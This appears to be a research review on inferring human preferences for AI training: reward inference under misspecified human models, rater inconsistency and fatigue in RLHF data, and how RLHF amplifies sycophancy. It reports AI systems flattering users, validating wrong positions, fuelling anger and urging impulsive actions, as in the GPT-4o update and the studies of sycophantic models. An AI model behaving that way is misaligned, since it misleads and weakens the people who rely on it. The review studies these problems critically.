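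Examining how a person reaches a decision might help tell a bias from a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player whose hand loses to only one other. Her opponent bets confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want his money and have calculated that he is unlikely to hold the winning hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will. If the player were a computer program, an observer could check whether it had calculated the odds or studied the opponent's manner. To check this in a human, the observer would need to know what each pattern of brain activity represents, which nobody yet does.

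### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a learner could find out from a few weak assumptions. Evans and colleagues had specified the possible biases in advance. Shah and colleagues instead trained a neural network to imitate the person's planner, whatever its biases, and then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave as the person did.

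One approach is to assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. A second assumption is also needed, either that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to rational.

The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One was rational and five had a bias: two forms of present bias, short-sightedness, and too much or too little confidence that a move would succeed. Each of the six also had a version that chose with random noise, making twelve in all. The learner had 8,000 demonstrations. In the version with known goals, 7,000 came with the true rewards, and the learner had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. The researchers then planned the best route for the inferred rewards and measured the true reward it earned as a share of the highest possible.

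| What the learner assumed | Share of the highest reward, average of 12 |
|---|---|
| The person is rational | 67.0% |
| The person is rational apart from noise | 79.7% |
| The person's goals are known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| The person is close to rational | 86.4% |
| Only that the person plans in the same way throughout | 2.6% |

Learning the biases therefore worked better than assuming there were none, but only with some further assumption. The last row comes close to demonstrating the theorem. With the rational demonstrator, that learner correctly predicted 72% of moves in new layouts, more than any other method in the study, but its inferred rewards were almost worthless. A developer who compared the methods only on how well they predicted behaviour would have picked the one with the least accurate rewards.

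Shah and colleagues were nevertheless disappointed, because the neural network was an imperfect planner. When the demonstrator was rational, an exact planning algorithm earned 98% of the highest possible reward, about ten percentage points more than the networks that learned the planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from imperfect planning is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their detailed results are more favourable to learning. The exact algorithm did best for all six noise-free demonstrators, including the biased ones, but earned only about 9% for two of the noisy ones. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, it earned 72%, less than either method that learned the planner with a further assumption.

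Real people may also have different biases in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Developers could learn how Sam plans by watching him look for a cheap flight, where his goal is obvious, but they might learn nothing about how he behaves near a bottle of wine. A useful next experiment would be to assign goals to real people, learn their errors in one kind of task, and check whether knowing those errors improves the rewards inferred in a very different kind. If it didn't, developers would need to know people's goals in the same situations where those goals are in dispute.

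### What a slightly wrong model costs

Any model of a person will be wrong somewhere. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A system that attributed this to present bias instead might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

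That system's model of the person had the wrong bias altogether, whereas *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines models that are nearly right. The paper measures a model's error by its divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero if the model gives every action the right probability and grows as the model's probabilities move further from the real ones.

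Hong and colleagues first prove that a tiny error in the observer's model of a person can cause a huge error in the inferred reward. In their example, an observer wants to know whether someone prefers low or high numbers between 0 and 1. She picks 1, so he infers that she prefers high numbers. In fact she prefers low ones but wildly overrates numbers very close to 1. Because that range is so small, the observer's model is almost perfect on average, but the only choice he saw fell inside it. They consider such a case unlikely, since it requires the person's error to coincide exactly with the data.

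They then prove that under certain conditions the error stays in proportion:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The number c measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. If the divergence is 0.02, the bound is 0.08 when c is 0.5 and 4 when c is 0.01. A bound of 4 is useless if the quantity being inferred lies between 0 and 1.

The proof requires that one reward fits the data best and that a property called strong log-concavity holds. Roughly, this property means that as a goal becomes more important to someone, an action that has become less attractive never becomes attractive again. It can fail. A man who doesn't care about his health may drink red wine, one who cares a little may abstain, and one who cares a great deal may drink it because he has read that it protects the heart. An observer who sees a man drinking red wine could then be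 badly wrong about how much he cares about his health. Hong and colleagues give a similar counterexample on a grid of nine squares.

In their simulations, small divergences led to small errors in the reward. They also asked ten people to land a simulated spacecraft, and trained a program to imitate the group. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached a landing pad off to one side, so a learner that assumed near-perfect piloting would misjudge where they were trying to land. As the researchers made the assumed pilot more like the imitation, the learner's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily.

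This result is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to infer, and the researchers knew the answer. They also improved the model by mixing in more of the players' actual behaviour, which corrects every bias at once. A developer who corrects one bias but misses another has no such guarantee that the model will improve.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors each standard model can tolerate when data is unlimited. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the technical name for inferring rewards from behaviour.)

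- A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no errors at all.
- A model that assumes rationality plus noise still identifies the best course of action, provided that in every situation the person takes the best action more often than any other.
- The noisy model ranks all courses of action correctly only if its sole mistake is the value of beta.

Like the noisy model, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that a person usually chooses the better option. It doesn't fit Sam if he has a present bias, because he then usually chooses the worse one.

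No standard model guarantees the right answer if the observer misjudges how much the person discounts the future. Suppose a year of drinking gives Sam 10 points of benefit and causes an illness thirty years later that does him 40 points of harm. He multiplies harm by 0.95 for each year of delay, so the illness counts for 40 × 0.95³⁰ = 8.6 points now, and he drinks. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.97 concludes that the illness must do less than 10/0.97³⁰, or about 25, points of harm, which underestimates the harm by more than a third.

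Skalse and Abate noted that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give a nearly correct reward, but left the question open. They later concluded, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), that even very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure errors in the reward. Suppose Sam's true rewards are 0.01 for drinking and 0 for abstaining, and a learner infers 0 and 0.01. The squared error is only 0.0002, although the learner has his preference backwards. Inferring 1,000 and 0 would get his preference right but give an enormous squared error. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all courses of action in the same order. They add that in most real cases more than one reward function fits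 the data best, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when log-concavity should hold.

The two groups' results are compatible. Hong and colleagues show that some natural biases do limited damage. Simulations by Chan and colleagues support a similar conclusion, since knowing the kind of bias often helped even when the assumed strength was wrong. Skalse and Abate show that developers can't assume, without checking, that the damage will be limited. Hong and colleagues also warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could get a disastrously wrong reward without knowing it.

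Developers can at least test how much a conclusion depends on the assumed bias by varying it across its plausible range. The conclusion from Dana's pooled ratings is fragile, because a slightly lower beta for her late ratings changes which reply ranks first. If the same reply ranked first at every plausible setting, the exact model would matter much less.

### Whether there is a preference to recover

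These studies assume that the person has a true reward that the learner could get wrong. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden dispute a similar assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They criticise the "inner rational agent" that economists rely on when they try to "purify" a person's choices by removing the mistakes.

Their objection is clearest in the case of a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. Even with all the relevant information, unlimited attention, perfect reasoning and complete self-control, he might feel more like eating cake when he sees it first. That would not be an error of reasoning, so removing his errors would not reveal whether he really prefers cake or fruit.

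Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer can't identify the right reward function from behaviour alone. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's argument goes further. If it is correct, there may be no right reward function to identify, and a developer who makes a normative assumption would then be creating the preference they claim to have found.

Experiments could settle part of this. Researchers could remove the suspected causes of error one at a time, by giving people information, time or sleep, and see whether their choices converge. If Dana's ratings became consistent once she knew how long it takes to find a job, that would be good evidence that she had a stable preference and had been mistaken about a fact. If the customer still took whatever was at the front after learning about the effect, there would be no error left for purification to remove. Convergence would not be complete proof,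 however, because the procedure might have created the preference it seemed to reveal.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer a way to judge welfare from choices alone, without assuming an inner agent. They record each choice together with its circumstances, such as the time of day or the layout of the counter. Option A counts as better than option B if the person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the circumstances. This criterion doesn't rank cake against fruit, but it ranks both above a stale sandwich that the customer never takes when either is available.

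The criterion often cannot rank the options, as is also true of the cautious rule that gives every cognitive state a veto. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to discard a choice if independent evidence shows that the person misperceived the situation. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Evidence about habit and attention explains this as a mistake rather than a wish to be hit, so an analyst can discard the choice without a theory of the pedestrian's deepest wishes.

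Discarding a choice based on a mistake still requires the normative assumption that a choice counts only if the person understood what she was choosing. But people on both sides could accept that assumption. Sugden himself allows a correction for someone who misremembers which box holds the fruit. The remaining disagreement is about fear, craving and self-control, where a person may understand her options accurately and still choose differently from one hour to the next.

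If developers applied the criterion strictly, they could rank almost none of the replies Dana chooses between, because she sometimes picks reply A even when sober. They would have to relax it and compare what she usually chooses in each state. She usually picks B when sober and A after drinking, so the relaxed criterion ranks neither above the other. If the developers had evidence that drinking makes her forget she has only three weeks' savings, they could discard the ratings she gives after drinking and rank B above A. If she remembers her savings and is just less afraid, they have no misperception to justify discarding those ratings. They still couldn't rank A against B, but they could rank the offer to draft a letter and keep it until morning above B, because she prefers that offer to B in both states.

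## Whether raters' errors cancel out in the data

Averaging many ratings removes most of the independent error in them, but not a bias that raters share. The case for taking feedback as given therefore depends on which kind of error real ratings contain.

### Four types of answer

Averaging also assumes that raters have a stable preference for their errors to centre on. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often lack one. They draw on decades of survey research, starting with a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were close to random on several issues. People without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

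Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four types. The examples are scores that one person gave to the same chatbot reply on different occasions.

| Type | What happens | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | She forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask the question better and interpret the answer cautiously |
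| Measurement artifact | She misreads the task or the reply | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | She has a real view, though it may not be settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

They propose four tests of consistency to tell these types apart:

- Temporal: does she give the same item a similar score later?
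- Framing: does she give a similar score when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't?
- Order: does she choose the same reply when the two replies swap places?
- Cross-item: does she take a consistent position on different items that involve the same value?

These tests can't detect raters who understand the question differently. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "comforting" could both pass all four. Inconsistent answers can also still have some value. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks one reply in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for it that is worth training on.

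### Repeated and reworded questions

The researchers applied the temporal test to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. They compared the scores each person gave to replies to similar prompts, and found a gap of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. In a much wider pool of about 44,000 PRISM pairs, the rate was 55%, so it depends heavily on which pairs they compare. Some of the 136 gaps may also have been reasonable, because the replies differed in 71 of them.

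The researchers then examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were the same. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 cases involving greetings and other generic exchanges were among the non-attitudes. This follows partly from their definition, because they called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind it.

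These cases show that ratings can be unstable, but not that the errors lean the same way. If people score "Hello" more or less at random, averaging a large enough sample will remove most of the randomness.

The framing test gives more direct evidence about whether errors cancel out. It used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent apart from their wording.

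| Subject of the pair | Raters whose two scores differed by over 30 points | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Many people changed their scores for the app a great deal, but the changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out. About as many people made large changes to their scores for the reactor, yet the average fell by 15 points. The same amount of individual inconsistency can therefore leave a small or a large error in the average.

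The reactor result may not be an error. The first wording is about how to increase the reaction rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second is about a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater could reasonably find the second less worrying because reactors are meant to produce power. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to show how often wording shifts people's judgements in the same direction.

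### Removing noise or removing people

Ghafouri and colleagues also compared raters' overall harm scores with how inconsistent they were. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance of her scores in random sets of the same size

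A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across randomly chosen prompts. Raters with below-median ratios scored prompts as more harmful than the other raters did, by 13.19 points on average. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and her average harm score was −0.65. Inconsistent raters thus tended to score more leniently, so it would be wrong to treat their inconsistency as noise around a common average.

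According to the paper, removing the high-inconsistency raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by about 13 points. But the 13 points is the gap between those raters' mean and the mean of the rest. If the two groups are equal in size, removing one moves the overall mean by half that, about 6.6 points.

The paper's figure of 18.6% for flipped labels is also hard to match with its simulation. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took each panel's majority verdict on whether a prompt scored above 50 for harm. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters changed it on 11. The total of 28 is close to 18.6% of 150 prompts. If the percentage combines the two counts, removing the inconsistent raters alone flipped about 11% of labels, which would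 still be a substantial change to data used for safety training.

The filter can be defended as noise removal because it doesn't seem to target a demographic group. In a statistical model of 97 PluriHarms raters, characteristics such as age, education, politics and religion explained little or none of the inconsistency. Inattention doesn't fully explain it either, since it also appeared among people who passed attention checks.

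But the filter does remove a point of view, because it disproportionately excludes lenient raters. It may also exclude people who read carefully. Suppose two people score five prompts about drugs, ranging from how to store medicines safely to how to make a drug at home. One gives every prompt 80, while the other gives 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95. If their scores vary equally across the whole dataset, the second person has the higher inconsistency ratio, so the filter would remove her and keep the first, who objects to the topic. Yet the second person's scores may vary because she judged each request on its own.

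Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't prove an answer valid, and that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering improves a reward model. Developers could find out what they are removing by giving the excluded raters the same prompts again. If the raters give similarly lenient scores the second time, the filter is removing people who hold a lenient view, but if their scores vary widely, it is mostly removing noise.

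### Beliefs that raters share

Raters can also err together because they were all given the same impression of the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips showing legal driving. In each pair, one car was faster and the other left more room for mistakes.

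People who saw the crash chose the cautious clip more often than people who saw the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the other person was. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no introductory video.

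The result supports the idea that beliefs about a system's abilities change ratings, but the result depends on heavy filtering. The researchers recruited 259 people, of whom 146 passed the quality checks. They analysed 46 people per group and used only answers given with extreme confidence.

In a simulation, the same paper showed that such beliefs can make an agent perform worse. The agent crossed a small grid with cliffs, guided by feedback from a simulated rater who might misjudge how often it took a random step. When the agent never moved at random, it scored 7.92 on average with feedback from an accurate rater, but only 3.47 with feedback from a rater who thought it did so half the time. When the agent did move at random half the time, a rater who thought it never did trained it to walk too close to the cliffs.

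A shared briefing can give every rater the same mistaken belief, but it can also correct one. The paper suggests showing raters how the current system behaves before they compare its outputs, and keeping them updated during training.

### The hypothesis about strained raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that working conditions could have a similar effect. They hypothesise that raters under sustained psychological strain may come to favour replies that validate a person's feelings immediately and delay practical advice, but they have no ratings to test this. Their evidence comes mainly from content moderation, where reports describe repeated exposure to violent material, high workloads and little support. Workers might carry strain from moderation into preference rating, or develop it while rating conversations about abuse and suicide.

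If strain affects a fraction f of the ratings and raises the chance of choosing the validating reply by d in those ratings, the pooled chance rises by f × d. With 20% of ratings affected and a 15-percentage-point increase in those ratings, the pooled chance rises by 3 points. If raters would otherwise be evenly split, the fitted reward difference rises from zero to log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. With the penalty used for Dana (lambda = 0.5), a trained system that would otherwise give the validating reply 50% of the time gives it 56% of the time.

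Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of content may also make similar judgements. This reduces the number of independent opinions:

effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Here N is the total number of raters and n is the number in each group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, the formula gives the equivalent of 1,000/20.9, or about 48, independent raters. The expected shift is still 3 points, but the typical chance error in the share of raters choosing a reply grows from about 1.6 points to about 7.2. A real 3-point bias would be hard to detect in such data, and chance could produce a larger distortion in either direction. The 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

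Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

1. The longer raters have been exposed to distressing content, the more they favour validating replies.
2. Trained models show the validating style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral questions.
3. Models whose raters came from different groups and worked under different conditions differ most on prompts about trauma.
4. On prompts from people in distress, affected models offer more validation relative to practical redirection.
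5. On prompts between emotional support and a safety refusal, affected models tend to engage supportively instead of giving a standard refusal.

Testing the first prediction requires private records of individual raters, but researchers can check the second on public models. Fully testing the others requires comparing models whose raters worked under different conditions, and developers rarely publish information about those conditions.

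The first prediction is the most useful because the other four concern what models write, and a warm style could come from a deliberate design choice, a system prompt or other training data. The proposed pilot study would examine three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model. It could show whether the measures of validation work, but not whether strained people caused the validation, because some of Tulu 3's preference ratings came from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

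One result should make developers cautious about assuming that long-term stress changes judgement. *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* includes a pre-registered replication in which 208 participants with usable data filled in a stress questionnaire and made choices in 24 moral scenarios. It found no detectable effect of stress on those choices. However, the scenarios are quite different from choosing between two comforting replies, and a study of this size could miss a small effect.

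### Experiments on arousal and other conditions

Some short, intense states appear to push many people in the same direction. In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) had male college students answer hypothetical questions about sex, either in a neutral state or while sexually aroused. According to *Rare, but potentially risky, high individual increase of self-reported sexual arousal*, the aroused students were more willing to take sexual risks and to behave in morally questionable ways to get sex. They also seemed to have little insight into how arousal affected their judgement. If that is true of other states, asking raters whether they feel fit to judge may not reveal a problem.

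Later work gives the finding some support, although the size of the effect is uncertain. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis that repeated the test with 91 men and women, found that arousal affected sexual decisions less than in the original study. Crosby et al. (2021) describe an experiment in which men took more risks at blackjack after seeing attractive faces. A later study found a similar effect in both sexes. Kim and Zauberman (2013) found that sexual cues made people more impatient for financial rewards, so the influence may also extend to decisions about money.

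Some effects of this kind are unreliable. Earlier research suggested that cold temperatures make people more utilitarian in moral dilemmas, meaning more willing to harm one person to save several. But *The Role of Temperature in Moral Decision-Making* (Sudo, Nakashima and colleagues, 2021) reported that this effect had limited reproducibility. Developers should therefore be wary of adjusting ratings based on a single experiment.

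These studies make it plausible that a temporary state can shift people's preferences in the same direction. But they didn't test drunkenness or have people compare an assistant's replies, so they don't show how far drinking would shift ratings like Dana's.

### Fatigue in annotation records

Records of people labelling data are closer to RLHF, and they suggest that fatigue affects some workers much more than others. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 online workers each labelled the contents of 200 images, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. It found 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of the session. One was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Others declined gradually while still passing the attention checks.

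Tired people can fall into a pattern when labelling is a matter of judgement, as well as when there are right answers, as with image labels. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and agreement between the annotators fell most steeply in the later batches. The paper interprets the longer runs as people working on autopilot. If so, each person's errors would favour the label they were repeating, and the errors would cancel out only if different people repeated different labels. With three annotators, it's hard to rule out other causes, such as later batches containing more texts of one kind.

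*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) gives a counterexample. Two annotators marked whether they found certain phrases in research papers annoying, and the researchers secretly repeated 80 items. The first annotator gave the same label both times on 61 of them, and the second on 67. The first annotator's changes were balanced, with three items becoming annoying and four ceasing to be. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat within each batch, but for recent papers it rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. A check within a single session would have missed the rise, which could have come from her mood or from what she had learned between batches.

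*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that considers annotators' mood and fatigue when choosing who should label an item. But its tests simulated two days of work by annotators whose fatigue rose as they completed more labels. Because the effect of fatigue was built into the simulation, the results aren't evidence of how real raters behave.

### Logs and an experiment that could settle it

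Developers who hold the rating records could answer much of this themselves. They would need an anonymous identifier for each rater, the time and order of every rating, and a record of breaks, recent exposure to distressing material and any change in instructions. Data on how raters read the replies would also help. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record which parts of two replies people read before choosing one. The same method could show whether raters start skipping the ends of long replies late in a shift, which might explain a growing preference for short ones.

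Hidden repeats are the cheapest addition. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

The timing of repeated comparisons matters. If Dana compares replies A and B on two evenings chosen at random, she gives the same answer only 50% of the time, which Ghafouri and colleagues would take as a sign of a non-attitude. But if she makes both comparisons in the same state and doesn't remember her first answer, she agrees with herself 61% of the time when sober and 79% after drinking, or 68% when weighted by how often she rates in each state. The difference between 68% within an evening and 50% across evenings shows that something about the evening affects her answers. A filter based only on the 50% figure would discard her as someone with no opinion, although she has one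 opinion when sober and another after drinking.

Agreement rates don't show which way raters move, so developers should also run an experiment. They could randomly assign some comparisons to the start of each rater's shift and others to the end. Comparing each rater's early and late ratings would remove lasting differences between raters and employers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point change from an even split, developers would need roughly 4,400 independent ratings from each end of the shift. Large developers could probably collect that many during ordinary work.

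To test the strain hypothesis, they could also randomise the length of breaks and, within normal limits, the share of distressing prompts. They would then measure how often raters choose the validating reply when shown the same pairs of replies. Deliberately distressing people would require ethical review, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that it could retraumatise some raters.

If fatigue shifted most raters towards the same kind of reply, developers would have to change the working conditions or correct for the shift. For paid raters, they could reasonably correct towards the judgements people make when rested. For a user such as Dana, the same experiment would measure the shift but not show which state's judgements to correct towards.

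## Whether people later endorse what they rated highly

One way to choose between Dana's states is to see which judgements she stands by later. If she gives reply A a thumbs-up at midnight and still approves of it a week later, taking her feedback as given and deferring to her reflection lead to the same reward. The rewards differ only when she changes her mind, so it matters how often people do. The shopping experiment on hindsight feedback found a large gap within minutes, but its participants were given tasks that were easy to judge. Evidence about people's own problems is harder to interpret.

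### Choices made in advance

In 1998, psychologists Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen studied a simple version of this question by asking about 200 people to choose a healthy or an unhealthy snack to receive a week later. Some would get it straight after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they would probably be hungry. When the snacks arrived, participants could change their minds, and far more took an unhealthy snack than had chosen one in advance.

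People who were hungry when they chose in advance picked more unhealthy snacks for the following week than people who had just eaten. Because a passing state affected the advance choice too, it is harder to treat that choice as the considered one and the switch as a lapse.

The comparison also doesn't show which choice people would endorse afterward. Someone might regret eating the chocolate, or wish she had chosen it over an apple. Researchers would have to ask a third time, after the snack, to find out.

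### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, four days after its release began. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Dana's reply A resembles this behaviour.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

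A small change in weights can change which reply scores higher. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering reply scores 0.5 points below a frank one on the main signal and 1 point above it on users' ratings. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and 20% on the ratings, the flattering reply's combined score is 0.2 points lower than the frank one's. With a 60–40 split, it is 0.1 points higher.

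OpenAI had conflicting evidence about the problem before the release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

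The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

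This is the clearest public case of a developer deciding that favourable ratings had misled it. It is weaker evidence that the people who gave those ratings changed their minds, because OpenAI did not report asking them again and the users who complained may have been different people. OpenAI also did not publish a test that removed the thumbs-up signal and left the other changes in place, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed.

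### The preference for agreement

Researchers had already found a preference for agreement in the data used for RLHF. In the main early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed that several commercial assistants tended to agree with users at the expense of the truth. They then looked for a cause in a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* adds that this remained true after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

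A preference for replies that agree with the rater doesn't by itself show that the rater would later regret a rating. A person might knowingly prefer a supportive reply to an accurate one, and go on preferring it. To call the preference a mistake, developers need to know how the agreement affects the people who receive it.

Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, released as a preprint in October 2025 and published in *Science* in March 2026. They first found that 11 language models, when given general requests for advice, endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the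 models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of the approving version relative to the disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

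| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

People nevertheless rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Telling them the advice came from an AI rather than a person lowered their opinion of it, but didn't significantly reduce its effect on their judgement. Some described the approving chatbot as objective or fair, even when it had only repeated their own view.

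Two features of the design limit what these results show. The researchers compared approving chatbots with disapproving ones but included no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference could therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. In the third experiment, the researchers also had only one side's account of each real conflict. Some participants may have been in the right, so their greater confidence would not be an error.

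The results still raise a problem for checking ratings by asking people again later. If a flattering reply convinces someone that she was right, she has less reason to withdraw her approval of it, and the reply has partly shaped her later judgement. Cheng and colleagues measured people's views after the exchange but did not report a later rating.

### How training amplifies a small preference

Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong one in the trained system. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains this with the formula used earlier for Dana, in which training multiplies the odds of one reply against another by exp(reward difference/lambda). Suppose a user states a false belief and raters prefer the agreeing reply to the correcting one 55% of the time. The fitted reward difference is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

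| Starting model agrees with the false belief | After training, lambda = 0.5 | After training, lambda = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 39% | 76% |
| 1% of the time | 1.5% | 7% |

The increase is largest when the starting model wavers. A model that almost always corrects the user gives training few agreeing replies to reinforce.

With many possible replies, the strength of each preference matters as well as its direction. Under weak training pressure, agreement increases if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 95% of the time in the tenth. The log-odds of choosing agreement then average about −0.11, so training slightly reduces agreement even though raters favoured it in most pairs.

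To see how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a mistaken belief from the user, such as a tentative guess at the answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Generating more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement with the mistake more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

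The researchers also derive a correction that stops training from increasing agreement, and prove that it changes the trained policy as little as possible. In the two-reply example, developers would subtract 0.20 from the reward of the agreeing reply, and the system would keep agreeing 30% of the time. The researchers have not tested the correction in training. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which people can express through tone or by leaving things out.

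More importantly for Dana, the correction applies only when the user's belief is false. It could apply to her claim that she will find a job within a week, but not to her wish to leave.

### Ratings and regret in real conversations

The largest study of real use comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, two of whom work at Anthropic. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading users' raw messages. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone:

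- It could distort her picture of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion.
- It could replace her moral judgement, for instance by declaring her partner toxic.
- It could replace her own action, for instance by scripting a break-up message that she sends unchanged.

The researchers call these risks "potential" because a single conversation seldom shows what someone values or does afterwards. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate and severe cases together reached about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% in software development.

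The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had chosen to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. This pattern held across subject areas, so a tendency to rate personal conversations more generously does not fully explain it.

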